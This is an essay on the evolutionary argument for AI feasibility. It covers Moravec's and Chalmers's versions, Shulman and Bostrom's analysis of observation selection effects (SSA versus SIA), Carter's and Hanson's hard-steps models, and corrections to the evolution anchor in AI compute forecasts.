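# How hard intelligence was to evolve, and whether simulated environments can produce general intelligence

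## The argument from evolution to artificial intelligence

The evolutionary argument for artificial intelligence is that engineers can probably produce human-level intelligence because blind evolution did. Since the 1970s, roboticists and philosophers have used it to argue that machines with human abilities are feasible, and sometimes that they are near. Almost everyone in the debate accepts that evolution produced human intelligence, but they disagree about whether this shows that engineers can too. Evolution may have succeeded through luck, and whatever a living planet contributed may be hard to reproduce in a computer.

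### Moravec's and Chalmers's versions

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, gave an early version of the argument in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), which compared AI with heavier-than-air flight. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane, and in his view clever animals show the same for thought. He argued that an aircraft is very hard to design if its engine is too weak, but with a strong enough engine even a crude shape will fly, and designers can refine it afterwards. Moravec thought AI researchers similarly lacked computing power. He estimated that the computers of the day were about a million times less powerful than an intelligent nervous system, and expected that electronics could close the gap in a decade.

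Moravec (1976) stated the general rule behind the comparison in a companion essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, which he revised in 1978. The rule is that if nature has evolved something, designing an equally good one is not impossibly difficult.

*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is an unsigned reply kept among the computer files of John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. Its writer saw no guarantee that the ideas of 1976 would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster, and suspected that existing computers would be powerful enough if programmed well enough. On this view, researchers lacked an understanding of intelligence, and the existence of brains does not provide it.

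Flight is also a favorable example, because people choose it knowing that engineers succeeded. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, an imaginary doubter of early aviation objects that evolution needed billions of generations to produce birds, so engineers might have to breed flying machines through generations of crashes. The historical data contradicted the doubter. But evolution also produced bacteria, which copy themselves from simple nutrients, and engineers have so far built nothing comparable from raw materials.

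The philosopher David Chalmers put the argument into a form that is easier to inspect. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave it two premises:

- Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
- If evolution produced human-level intelligence, then we can produce AI before long.

Chalmers concludes that there will be AI before long, which for him could mean centuries, unless a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it. Evolution works without foresight, so people, who have some, should in principle be able to get the same result much faster. This supports the premise that if evolution produced intelligence, people can produce AI.

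Chalmers saw several ways to resist this argument. Evolution might have needed a history too complex for anyone to duplicate, or an enormous amount of luck. To clarify the argument, he added the words "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, so that anyone who suspects extraordinary luck has to reject the premise about what evolution did. The rewording makes the step from evolution to engineering more plausible, but it also makes the premise about evolution a stronger claim. We know that humans evolved, but their existence does not establish that they did so without extraordinary luck.

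### Natural selection as a search

Natural selection occurs when organisms differ, pass some of their differences on, and leave more or fewer descendants depending on how well they cope with their surroundings. Repeated over many generations, this amounts to an undirected search through possible designs.

In 1932 the geneticist Sewall Wright pictured evolution's search as movement over a landscape. Each location is a genotype, one version of the genetic sequence, and its height is fitness, or success in reproduction. Mutations move a population to neighbouring locations, and selection favours the steps that lead up. If a smooth slope runs from a simple nervous system to a human brain, small improvements will add up. But a population can get stuck at a local peak, a genotype from which any one mutation leads down. The peak may be far below the best design available, but selection alone will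 not carry the population through the valley in between.

In the past few years, biologists have begun to measure how often this happens. Papkou et al. (2023), in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, altered nine DNA letters in one gene of the bacterium *E. coli*. With four possible letters at each site, there are 4⁹, or 262,144, versions, and the team measured the fitness of nearly all of them in the presence of an antibiotic. After setting aside about half, nearly all of which barely functioned, they counted 514 peaks where a population could get stuck. About three-quarters of simulated populations, climbing one mutation at a time, still ended on one of the 74 highest. According to Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to 'Peak' Fitness* (2023), the highest peaks often had very wide slopes, so many genotypes started out already on the way to the top.

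The result does not generalise well. In *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, Li and Zhang (2025) simulated the same kind of climb on six measured landscapes, including the *E. coli* one. The chance of ending on one of the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. In one series of artificial landscapes, the chance fell from 96.3% to 26.4% as they increased the ruggedness. In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2026) mapped short stretches of DNA to which three gene-controlling proteins bind. They found more than 2,000 peaks, and only about 10% of simulated populations reached one that gave strong control of the gene. That is far below the earlier three-quarters, though the percentages are not strictly comparable because their threshold for a good peak differs from Li and Zhang's.

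Li, Majic and Westmann (2026), in *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, review many such experiments and conclude that evolving populations can often cross rugged landscapes, because the many directions they can move in frequently include a way around a valley. They also warn that each map holds only for the organism, trait and conditions tested. Changing the temperature or the dose of a drug moves the peaks.

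This evidence is suggestive at best about the evolution of intelligence, because these maps cover only a handful of sites in a gene or protein, and nobody has one for brains. The maps do count against the idea that local peaks must always halt evolution. They also show that the environment helps shape the landscape, which matters to anyone who hopes to choose that environment.

### The selection effect

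An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them. Similarly, a researcher who interviews only lottery winners cannot learn the odds of winning from them, because everyone interviewed will have won whether the odds were one in ten or one in a hundred million.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) apply the point to evolution. Every civilisation that evolved will find that its own planet produced intelligence, whether most planets with life do so (which they call Non-hard Intelligence) or almost none do (Hard Intelligence). Human existence is therefore weak evidence for the claim on which Chalmers's rewording depends, at least on the most straightforward way of reasoning about such evidence.

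The lottery researcher can still learn about the odds by asking winners whether they bought only one ticket and whether their neighbours also won, because winning guarantees neither. The history of life contains facts of the same kind, such as when the major changes happened and how clever the animals outside the human line became.

### How engineers train an AI system

A modern AI system is a program with a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for any input. Training changes the parameters to improve a score. The inputs come either from a fixed dataset or from an environment, meaning whatever supplies the system's observations, accepts its actions and scores the results. For a chess program, the environment is the rules, an opponent and the outcome of the game.

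Evolutionary search is the method closest to natural evolution. The engineer makes many copies of a system, changes each at random, runs them all, keeps the best scorers and repeats. The method needs only one number per candidate, such as the time a simulated robot took to cross a room. But the engineer cannot tell from this number which changes helped, so the search can take a great many trials.

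In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, and an algorithm adjusts it to favour those that earn more reward. For example, a program in a maze might turn left at some junction 30% of the time. If left turns there tend to precede finding the exit, training raises that percentage. Rewards often arrive long after the actions that led to them, and much of the difficulty is in working out which actions those were. Games allow a useful variant called self-play, in which the system trains against copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does.

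In text prediction, the system reads a passage and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), without taking any actions. The penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. A probability of 0.2 gives a penalty of about 1.61, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.69. Calculus is then used to find the direction of change that would have reduced the penalty for every parameter at once, so each token of text yields a detailed correction. Developers of language models use this method for pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, and commonly follow it with reinforcement learning.

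Each of these methods rewards performance on whatever the engineers score, rather than general ability as such. Any wider ability depends on transfer, which is improvement on tasks unlike those in training. Changing the method does not remove the problem of landscapes, because an algorithm that follows slopes can also settle where no small change helps.

Natural evolution does not fit exactly into any one of the three. Selection acts on genomes over generations, but the genomes build brains that do much of their learning after birth, which Moravec describes as a new medium for the growth of complexity. Engineers can imitate the slow process of selection, the fast process of learning, or neither. Chalmers accordingly lists artificial evolution and machine learning as separate routes to AI, and the evolutionary argument does not depend on using artificial evolution.

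### General intelligence and its proxies

Shulman and Bostrom count a system as human-level AI if it matches or exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest, and "general intelligence" has the same meaning below. They thought it unlikely that any system would be uniformly at the human level, because software already far outdid people in many fields.

Test scores are an imperfect guide to general intelligence. In March 1977 a chess program from Northwestern University won the Minnesota Open against strong human players. Moravec reported that the most disappointing results in AI in the same period were in seeing, hearing and common-sense reasoning, which people do without effort. Among humans, scores on different mental tests tend to rise and fall together, so a test of one ability gives some information about others. Chalmers points out that these correlations need not hold in artificial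 systems. A high score is good evidence of ability on the tasks in the test but much weaker evidence of ability on other tasks, particularly when the developers trained the system on something similar to the test.

Brain size is often the best available measure of intelligence for extinct relatives of humans, because fossil skulls preserve volume and very little about behaviour. Among living animals, it overstates the intelligence of some and understates that of others. Moravec gave elephants brains about six times the human size and killer whales seven times. Those multiples are too high by modern measurements, but both animals do have larger brains than people. He concluded that humans are probably not the most individually intelligent animals; according to the reply in McCarthy's files, they probably are. Crows and ravens have tiny brains, yet Moravec ranked some birds with the highest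 mammals. Volume doesn't show how many neurons a brain has, how they connect, or how much of the brain is devoted to running a large body.

### Two separate questions

One question is how improbable human intelligence was, given a planet with life on it. Another is what an artificial environment must contain to produce general intelligence. Writers on the evolutionary argument can easily shift from one question to the other because Earth's history seems relevant to both.

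If intelligence turns out to be extremely rare among planets with life, the reason might be a step that engineers never have to take, such as the origin of complex cells. Shulman and Bostrom note that engineers run their computers on electrical power and do not need to reinvent the molecules that power a cell. That kind of rarity would not be an obstacle to AI. But if the improbable step was arriving at a workable way of learning and reasoning, the obstacle could be severe. Knowing how rare intelligence is would not be enough to determine which kind of step was responsible.

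If instead most planets with life produce intelligence, each would still have had a fully detailed physical world, vast populations of competing organisms and billions of years in which to do so. Engineers must supply or replace all of these. Someone could therefore accept that intelligence evolves easily and still doubt that a simulated world that takes little computation to run contains enough to produce it. Whether a training environment must resemble nature is a separate dispute.

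Producing general intelligence in the laboratory would prove that a route to it exists, but not show how often unguided evolution finds one. This limit is clearest for systems trained on human writing, because their training data comes from an intelligence that had already evolved. If a simulated world produced nothing intelligent, the cause could be the simulation, the training method or the amount of computing, so intelligence might still have been easy to evolve on Earth.

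## Shulman and Bostrom on whether intelligence was hard to evolve

Shulman and Bostrom split the evolutionary argument into two versions, one about how difficult it is to build intelligence by any method and one about repeating evolution on computers. Both assume that intelligence was not hard to evolve, and Shulman and Bostrom devote most of their paper to whether anyone living on a planet where intelligence evolved can know this.

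### The two arguments

The argument from problem difficulty has four premises:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, then doing so was "non-hard" for evolution.
3. If it was non-hard for evolution, then building human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If building it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably manage it before long.

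Shulman and Bostrom accept that evolution produced human intelligence, and they grant that engineers will solve a problem that is not extremely difficult. They are more careful about inferring that human intelligence is not extremely difficult for engineers to produce because evolution produced it. People might make this inference because they think AI researchers are good at finding new tricks, but the history of life is no evidence of that. Anyone confident enough in researchers' ingenuity would expect them to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution, and so would not need the evolutionary argument.

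The argument from evolutionary algorithms, which is specifically about evolutionary search, keeps the first two premises and adds that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, within a human timescale, all the selection that led to human intelligence. Engineers could then get a similar result by running the search. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that computers would be fast enough, because they estimated that the search would need more computation than even another century of steady hardware improvement would provide. The evolutionary case for AI therefore depended mostly on the argument from problem difficulty.

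If intelligence was hard to evolve, both arguments fail. Suppose only one living planet in a million produces it. A faithful simulation of Earth's history would then probably not produce intelligence, and engineers would need to run about a million such simulations to expect one success. They also couldn't infer from evolution's success that the problem is manageable.

### The two scenarios

Shulman and Bostrom define "non-hard" by contrasting two scenarios. In Non-hard Intelligence, there are many simple algorithms for intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the most primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life develop human-level intelligence. In Hard Intelligence, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life develops it. That number illustrates extreme luck and is not an estimate.

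The claim that our existence cannot distinguish these scenarios depends on the universe being so large that intelligent life evolves somewhere in both, as in cosmological theories in which the universe is infinite. The observable universe probably has no more than 10²⁴ planets, according to *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* (2007). If there were no other planets, intelligent life would almost certainly not evolve under Hard Intelligence, so the existence of even one civilisation would be strong evidence against it.

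### God's Coin Toss

Philosophers disagree about how to reason when the evidence includes the fact that you exist to see it. Shulman and Bostrom introduce the two leading approaches with a thought experiment called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room. You are one of these people, you know all this, and you discover that your room number is between 1 and 10. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

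The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of the observers in your reference class. The reference class is the group you treat yourself as having been drawn from, and here it might be everyone God created. Before you see your room number, SSA gives heads a probability of 1/2. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to get one of the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, the chance was 10 in 1,000, or 1/100. The probability of heads is now

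(1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101,

or about 99%.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the rule that, other things equal, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Shulman and Bostrom use it together with SSA and call the combination SIA. To apply it, you multiply each hypothesis's ordinary probability by the number of observers whose situation you could not tell apart from your own, then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. Before you see your room number, ten people would be in your situation after heads and a thousand after tails, so tails is 100 times as likely as heads. Once you know that you are in one of the first ten rooms, the number is ten either way, so heads and tails are equally likely.

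| Rule | Probability of heads before seeing the number | Probability of heads after seeing a number from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA, with everyone God created in the reference class | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SSA, with only people who know they are in rooms 1 to 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The choice of reference class changes the answer under SSA but not under SIA, so long as the class includes everyone whose situation looks the same as yours. Under SIA, widening the class makes a hypothesis more probable because it then counts more observers, and less probable by the same factor because people in your situation are a smaller share of the class.

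### What each rule implies about evolution

If you use SSA with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, your existence doesn't change the odds between Hard and Non-hard Intelligence, because under either scenario everyone in that class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved.

Other facts about Earth can still be evidence of how likely intelligence was to evolve. Shulman and Bostrom's example is echolocation. If you thought it equally likely that 1% or 100% of planets with observers like us have animals that echolocate, then learning about bats should make you favour the 100% hypothesis by 100 to 1. This works because civilisations can exist on planets without bats, so it does not work for anything our ancestors needed to become intelligent. Observation selection could therefore be hiding enormous luck in the origin of life, complex cells or nervous systems, or even in the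 layout of the Solar System. *Observational Selection Effects in Quantum Cosmology* likewise holds that only steps off our ancestral line can be argued to be probable on planets that have got as far as those steps.

Under SIA, your existence is very strong evidence that intelligence is not hard to evolve. If Non-hard Intelligence is true, there are up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us, so its odds improve by the same factor. Even if all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times likelier, Non-hard Intelligence would still be favored by up to 10⁹⁷⁶ to 1. Shulman and Bostrom remark that someone who believed in SIA should happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not hard to evolve.

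SIA depends on the number of observers, not on the reasons for that number. Suppose that life starts on one planet in ten and produces intelligence on one in a million of those, or that life starts on one planet in a million and produces intelligence on one in ten of those. Either way, one planet in ten million has intelligent life, so SIA does not favour either hypothesis. SIA therefore provides strong evidence against extreme rarity, but only weak evidence about where any remaining difficulty lies, which is what an engineer needs to know.

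### Late arrival, an empty sky and simulations

The factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is an upper limit because SIA counts only observers whose evidence matches ours. Part of our evidence is that humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed. If intelligence evolved quickly and reliably, there would be more civilisations, but few would arise on a planet as old as ours. Shulman and Bostrom think this might favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence usually takes several billion years and evolves on many living planets but not all.

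We also see no sign of aliens. If intelligent life were common, some of it might have settled the Earth before humans could evolve, or at least have become visible. The economist Robin Hanson uses the name Great Filter for whatever barriers prevent lifeless matter from becoming a civilisation that spreads through space. An early barrier, such as the origin of life, would make intelligence rare, while a late one would stop civilisations after they reached roughly our stage, perhaps because they destroy themselves or because interstellar travel is practically impossible.

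Either kind of barrier would explain why we see no alien civilisations, but SIA favours late ones because they allow more civilisations like ours. Suppose late barriers have a prior probability of only 0.1%, but would allow a billion times as many observers like us as early ones. Under SIA, odds of about 1,000 to 1 against late barriers then become about a million to 1 in their favour. This helps the evolutionary argument, because intelligence could be common even though we see no sign of it elsewhere.

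Grace (2010), in *Anthropic reasoning in the great filter*, applied three rival principles to the Great Filter and found that they imply a higher risk of human extinction than people would otherwise estimate, although some of the results for SSA depend on the parameters. The shift under SIA is large because scientists are so uncertain about early barriers. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, which Shulman wrote with Mark Xu, cites an analysis by Sandberg and colleagues that suggests over 200 orders of magnitude of uncertainty about how often life begins. Without SIA, we could easily be alone, but SIA makes our existence an overwhelming reason to reject very large early barriers.

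The possibility of computer simulations complicates this further. If simulated brains can be conscious, an advanced civilisation could create far more observers with our experiences than have ever evolved. Under SIA, even a small initial probability that we are in a simulation then grows to near certainty, because there would be so many simulated observers. Someone who rejects SIA can avoid this conclusion by doubting that anyone runs such simulations.

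Simulations also change what SIA implies about how common intelligence is. The number of simulated observers depends on how much matter civilisations turn into computers. Once civilisations are common enough to claim most of the matter in the universe, additional civilisations add few simulated observers. So SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than one case per solar system, though not with anything like 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Shulman and Bostrom add that SIA would then also favour AI being feasible, since advanced AI would make it easier to run very large simulated populations.

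### Whether SIA settles too much

Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that SIA leads to these large empirical conclusions on "seemingly almost a priori grounds", and that some people will find this objectionable. They also point out that if you give any positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us, SIA requires you to become certain of it.

Bostrom's best-known objection to SIA is a thought experiment called the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe down to two, and the evidence so far supports both equally. One theory predicts a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists plan a simple experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher says it is unnecessary because SIA makes the theory with more observers a trillion times more likely. Radford Neal notes in *Puzzles of Anthropic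 Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* that the philosopher would keep this view even if the experiment favored the other theory, since the chance of fraud, incompetence or bad luck is much greater than one in a trillion.

The SIA argument for Non-hard Intelligence has the same structure but involves a far larger number. If the philosopher is unreasonable, so is someone who dismisses Hard Intelligence without looking at any biology.

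Some defenders of SIA accept that the philosopher is right. Ken Olum does so in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, provided the two theories were about equally likely before anyone considered the number of observers. If the theory with the larger universe started with a tiny probability, that could cancel its advantage. Bostrom and Ćirković replied in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* that Olum's defence of SIA fails. *How to Select Observers* (2020) also sides with the critics, arguing that only one of the two theories is true and that the number of observers in each should make no difference when we choose between them.

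In *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* (2024), Matthew Adelstein replies by asking us to imagine an astronomical number of eggs, where either all of them hatch into people or only a few million do. If you hatch, it seems right to conclude that they probably all hatched, since otherwise your egg would almost certainly have stayed shut. Adelstein argues that the philosopher reasons in the same way, and that it should not matter whether possible people come with eggs. I doubt that this will persuade many critics. An egg exists whether or not it hatches, so there is something definite that could have failed to become you. The critics deny that any such thing existed before you did.

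Adelstein's other reply, which is more useful here, is that nobody should be completely sure of SIA, so nobody should be as confident as the philosopher. Suppose you are 80% confident in SIA and 20% in SSA, and the two scenarios are equally likely under SSA. Weighting the two answers by your confidence in each gives Hard Intelligence a probability of about 10%, nearly all of it from SSA. The biological evidence then matters a good deal, because it can change the probability under SSA.

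SIA may also undermine its own support for Non-hard Intelligence, because it implies certainty that the world is infinite. Adelstein notes that if the universe has infinitely many people, the Great Filter can be early or late without changing their number. The same seems to be true of how hard intelligence is to evolve. Even if it evolves on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets, an infinite universe contains infinitely many such planets, so counting observers favours neither scenario. Shulman and Bostrom say in a footnote that theories of infinite worlds need an additional measure over observers. A measure based on the density of observers in space would restore the preference for Non-hard Intelligence, but choosing it is a further assumption.

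### The cost of using SSA instead

Rejecting SIA also has strange results, most famously the Doomsday argument. We are unusually early if humanity goes on to have a vast number of members, but not if it ends soon. Under SSA with all humans in the reference class, our position is therefore evidence that humanity will end soon, by the same calculation that gave heads a probability of 100/101 in God's Coin Toss. SIA gives larger populations a higher prior probability, which cancels this effect exactly. In his 2001 critique, *Is Many Likelier than Few?*, Milan Ćirković finds no compelling reason to accept SIA apart from this cancellation.

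Adelstein thinks the cancellation is reason enough, and borrows a case from Bostrom to show why. Adam and Eve are the only people alive, and they know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. They firmly intend to have one unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. If Adam uses SSA and counts all humans, he should be nearly certain that the deer will come, because otherwise he would be one of the first two people out of billions. Bostrom accepts that Adam would be justified in expecting the deer, which Adelstein finds absurd.

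SSA can also lead people to dismiss scientific evidence. In another of Adelstein's cases, archaeologists find strong evidence that quadrillions of prehistoric people just like us once lived. A philosopher who uses SSA tells them that their data must be wrong, because it would make our place in history surprisingly late. *Noonday Argument* goes further, arguing in its abstract that reasoning that penalises theories for having more distinguishable observers leads to solipsism, the belief that you are the only being in the world.

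A user of SSA can avoid some of these results by changing the reference class, but that also changes what they can infer about intelligence from the history of life. If the class includes every creature that has experiences, then under Hard Intelligence almost all of its members are animals on planets that never produce a civilisation, and finding yourself human would be extremely surprising. It would be much less surprising under Non-hard Intelligence, so being human is strong evidence for that hypothesis, much as it is under SIA.

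If the class includes only beings with exactly our evidence, then all of them know about crows and bats and know that humans evolved late. These facts then can't favour one scenario over the other, as long as someone with our evidence exists in both. The same thing happened in God's Coin Toss when the class was limited to people who knew they were in rooms 1 to 10.

Shulman and Bostrom's use of the evolutionary record therefore needs a reference class in between, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Shulman's slides for a talk on the same subject, *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, use planets with civilisations, so each planet counts once however many people live on it. This seems a sensible choice for questions about evolution, but SSA itself does not determine which class is correct.

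### Corrections to AI forecasts

The selection effect also matters for forecasts that use evolution to estimate how much computing AI will need. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report forecast when developers would be able to afford enough computing to train transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as much impact as the Industrial Revolution. One of its six estimates of the computing required, the evolution anchor, equals all the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons, as Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains. This is about 10⁴¹ FLOP (computer arithmetic operations). Cotra gave this estimate a weight of 10% in the forecast.

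The anchor is a rough upper limit on the computation needed, assuming engineers can search at least as efficiently as natural selection. Ege Erdil points out in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* that the limit may be too low if Earth was lucky. If that much computation produces intelligence on only one planet in a thousand, engineers might need a thousand times more. In general, they would have to divide the estimate by the probability of success. The selection effect hides this probability from us, so the upper limit could be worthless.

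A commenter replied that running many independent searches and keeping the best is much less useful than running one search for longer. Erdil then used a model of Hanson's to work out how much longer. In this model, intelligence requires *N* hard steps, each of which would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. As long as the chance of completing them all in time *T* is small, it grows as *T*ᴺ, so doubling the time multiplies the chance by 2ᴺ.

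From Hanson's estimate of how far apart expanding civilisations are, Erdil put the chance per planet at about 10⁻²⁰ over ten billion years. To get roughly even odds on one planet, you would need to multiply the time by 10 to the power 20/*N*:

- With one hard step, the factor is 10²⁰.
- With two, it is 10¹⁰.
- With ten, it is only 100.

So if there were many hard steps, making up for Earth's luck by running a longer simulation takes fairly little extra computation. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) reviews this work and summarises the correction for luck as between zero and six orders of magnitude, which would put the anchor between 10⁴¹ and 10⁴⁷ FLOP. No correction is needed if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all evolved in the last ten million years or so, which is too short a time for a hard step to be likely.

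As Ahuja and Schmidt say, these numbers depend heavily on Hanson's model. The 10⁻²⁰ figure is also the chance of producing a civilisation that expands through space. If most civilisations die out or don't expand, as SIA would suggest, then intelligence is more common than that figure implies and the correction is smaller. And if Earth was lucky only in the origin of life, engineers can ignore that luck.

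A larger anchor would have made Cotra's forecast later, and the forecast already looks too late. Its median date for AI at this level was 2053, and Tom Davidson's 2023 revision moved it to 2043. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, even 2043 now feels on the late side. This suggests that developers need much less computing than an upper limit based on evolution would allow. It is not evidence that intelligence is easy to evolve, because developers have not been repeating evolution.

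### The paper's conclusion

Shulman and Bostrom conclude that observation selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument, but not severely. The self-indication assumption (SIA) strongly supports the premise that intelligence was not hard to evolve. The self-sampling assumption (SSA) gives it mixed, perhaps moderate, support. Under SSA, intelligence could still have been extremely hard to evolve, but the evidence counts against many of the ways that could be true. The timing of life on Earth makes a long series of hard steps unlikely, although it also suggests that intelligence is not very easy to evolve. Clever animals outside the human line make it unlikely that evolving abilities like theirs was the main obstacle, at least once nervous systems existed.

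Shulman's slides list three possibilities that remain under SSA. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from simple animals. There may instead be a hard step between animals like monkeys, crows and octopuses and humans, in which case engineers could build something as clever as a crow and then get stuck. Or the unlikely step may have come much earlier, if the common ancestor of these animals happened to have a kind of nervous system that evolution could extend. That would help engineers, because they can study living brains that already have this design.

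## What the timing of life on Earth says

Every civilisation will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet, but some will have appeared early in the planet's habitable period and others late. Under SSA, the timing of our arrival is therefore evidence about how hard intelligence was to evolve.

### Carter's argument

The physicist Brandon Carter noticed that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is close to the time the Sun can support life here, though the two seem unrelated. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), Carter assumed that the Sun would support life here for about 10 billion years in all, so intelligence had taken about half the available time. A star's lifetime depends on how fast it burns hydrogen, while the speed of evolution depends on mutation and selection. Evolution might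 have needed a million years or many trillions, so it is odd that the two times are so close.

Carter asked how long intelligence would take to evolve, on average, if a planet like Earth stayed habitable for ever. He considered three possibilities:

- The average is much shorter than the habitable period. Most civilisations would then appear on young planets, and our late arrival would be very unusual.
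- The average is about the same as the habitable period. Our date of arrival would then be unsurprising, but only because of a coincidence between biology and astrophysics.
- The average is much longer than the habitable period. Almost all planets then fail to produce intelligence in time. The few that succeed must do so before their star makes them uninhabitable, and they typically use up much of the period, as Earth did.

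Carter concluded that the average is probably much longer, which means that intelligence is very rare even on planets like ours. His argument assumes that we have almost no idea beforehand how long evolution should take. Shulman and Bostrom describe this as a starting distribution so broad that only a small part of it lies between 1 and 10 billion years. If biologists had good reasons to expect an answer in that range, there would be no coincidence to explain.

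### Hard steps and Hanson's locks

Carter introduced hard steps to explain why intelligence would usually take longer than the habitable period. *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (Carter 2007) gives the example of throwing two sixes in a row. This takes 42 throws on average, so it is easy with time for hundreds of throws but hard with time for only a dozen.

We can learn little about how hard the hard steps were from their dates. Hanson (1998), in *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, imagines someone opening five locks by trial and error, without remembering which combinations they have tried. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average. The person has one hour to open all five, and we only hear about successes. In Hanson's example of a success, the locks took about 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. From these times you could guess which two locks were easiest, but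 not which of the other three was hardest, or that it was a hundred times harder than one of the others. Even a lock that took a million years on average would take only 0.2 or 0.3 hours in the successful runs, because any run in which it took longer than an hour was a failure.

Erdil's correction to the evolution anchor used the rule that the chance of completing *n* hard steps grows as the *n*th power of the time available. The rule is fairly simple to derive. Suppose that a step has a small constant chance λ of happening per unit of time once the previous step is complete. The chance that it happens within time *t* is 1 − e^(−λ*t*), which is very close to λ*t* when λ*t* is small. If *n* hard steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is about

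λ₁λ₂…λₙ × *t*ⁿ / *n*!

To find when intelligence appears on the planets where it does appear, we divide by the chance of completing the steps within the whole habitable period, *T*. The λs cancel, leaving (*t*/*T*)ⁿ, which depends on the number of hard steps but not on how hard they are.

The same reasoning gives the average gap between steps. If a very rare event happens within some period, it is about equally likely to have happened at any time in it. The dates of *n* hard steps are therefore like *n* random points on a line of length *T*. They cut the line into *n* + 1 pieces, each with an average length of *T*/(*n* + 1), and the last piece is the habitable time that remains after intelligence appears.

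### The numbers for Earth

Climate models have greatly reduced Carter's original estimate of the time left, because the Sun is getting brighter and will make the Earth too hot for complex life long before running out of hydrogen. Suppose the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years in total, and 4.4 billion of them, or 80%, have passed.

| Number of hard steps | Average time left after intelligence appears (billion years) | Share of successful planets on which it appears as early as on Earth |
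|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.83 | 64% |
| 4 | 1.10 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.69 | 21% |
| 12 | 0.42 | 7% |
| 20 | 0.26 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 1 in 5 billion |

Four hard steps fit best, because they would leave 1.1 billion years on average, which is what the Earth has left. With seven, only 0.8⁷, or 21%, of planets where intelligence evolves would produce it as early as ours did. Watson's (2008) best guess was also four. Carter originally proposed one or two steps, then raised this in 2007 to between four and eight. He preferred five if all of our evolution happened on Earth, or six if life began on Mars.

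These estimates are very rough. With four hard steps, the time left has a standard deviation of about 0.9 billion years, almost as large as its average. A single hard step also fits the evidence quite well, since 20% of successful planets would then be at least as late as ours. The date when the Earth becomes uninhabitable is uncertain too. In some recent models, complex life has another 1.9 billion years. The best fit is then only two or three hard steps, and with seven hard steps the share of successful planets as early as ours falls to 8%.

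A very large number of hard steps is much harder to defend. If every small improvement between the first nervous systems and the human brain had been a fluke, hundreds in all, we would expect humans to have appeared at the very end of the Earth's habitable period, but we appeared earlier.

### How one step could be enough

The limit on the number of hard steps does not limit their total difficulty. If a single step takes 55 billion years on average, about one planet in ten will complete it within 5.5 billion years. If the step takes 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as long, almost no planet will, and success will be as rare as under Hard Intelligence. But in both cases, the planets that complete the step would have the same distribution of completion dates. A series of moderately hard steps can also be very unlikely. Seven steps that each take 55 billion years on average would all happen within 5.5 billion years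 on only about one planet in 50 billion.

Shulman and Bostrom also infer from the model that at most one hard step has happened in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Two would be a remarkable coincidence. With four hard steps in all, the chance that one of the first three fell within six million years of the last is about 0.4%.

A single recent hard step would not be a coincidence, because the long wait comes before a hard step, and intelligence can follow quickly after the last one. The shortness of human evolution is therefore not a good reason to rule out a hard step within it, although Ahuja and Schmidt's review of the evolution anchor uses that reason to rule one out in the last ten million years. Carter's original two candidates were the origin of the genetic code and a "final breakthrough in cerebral development", presumably somewhere on the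 human line. A hard step there would weaken the evolutionary argument about as much as a hard step anywhere could.

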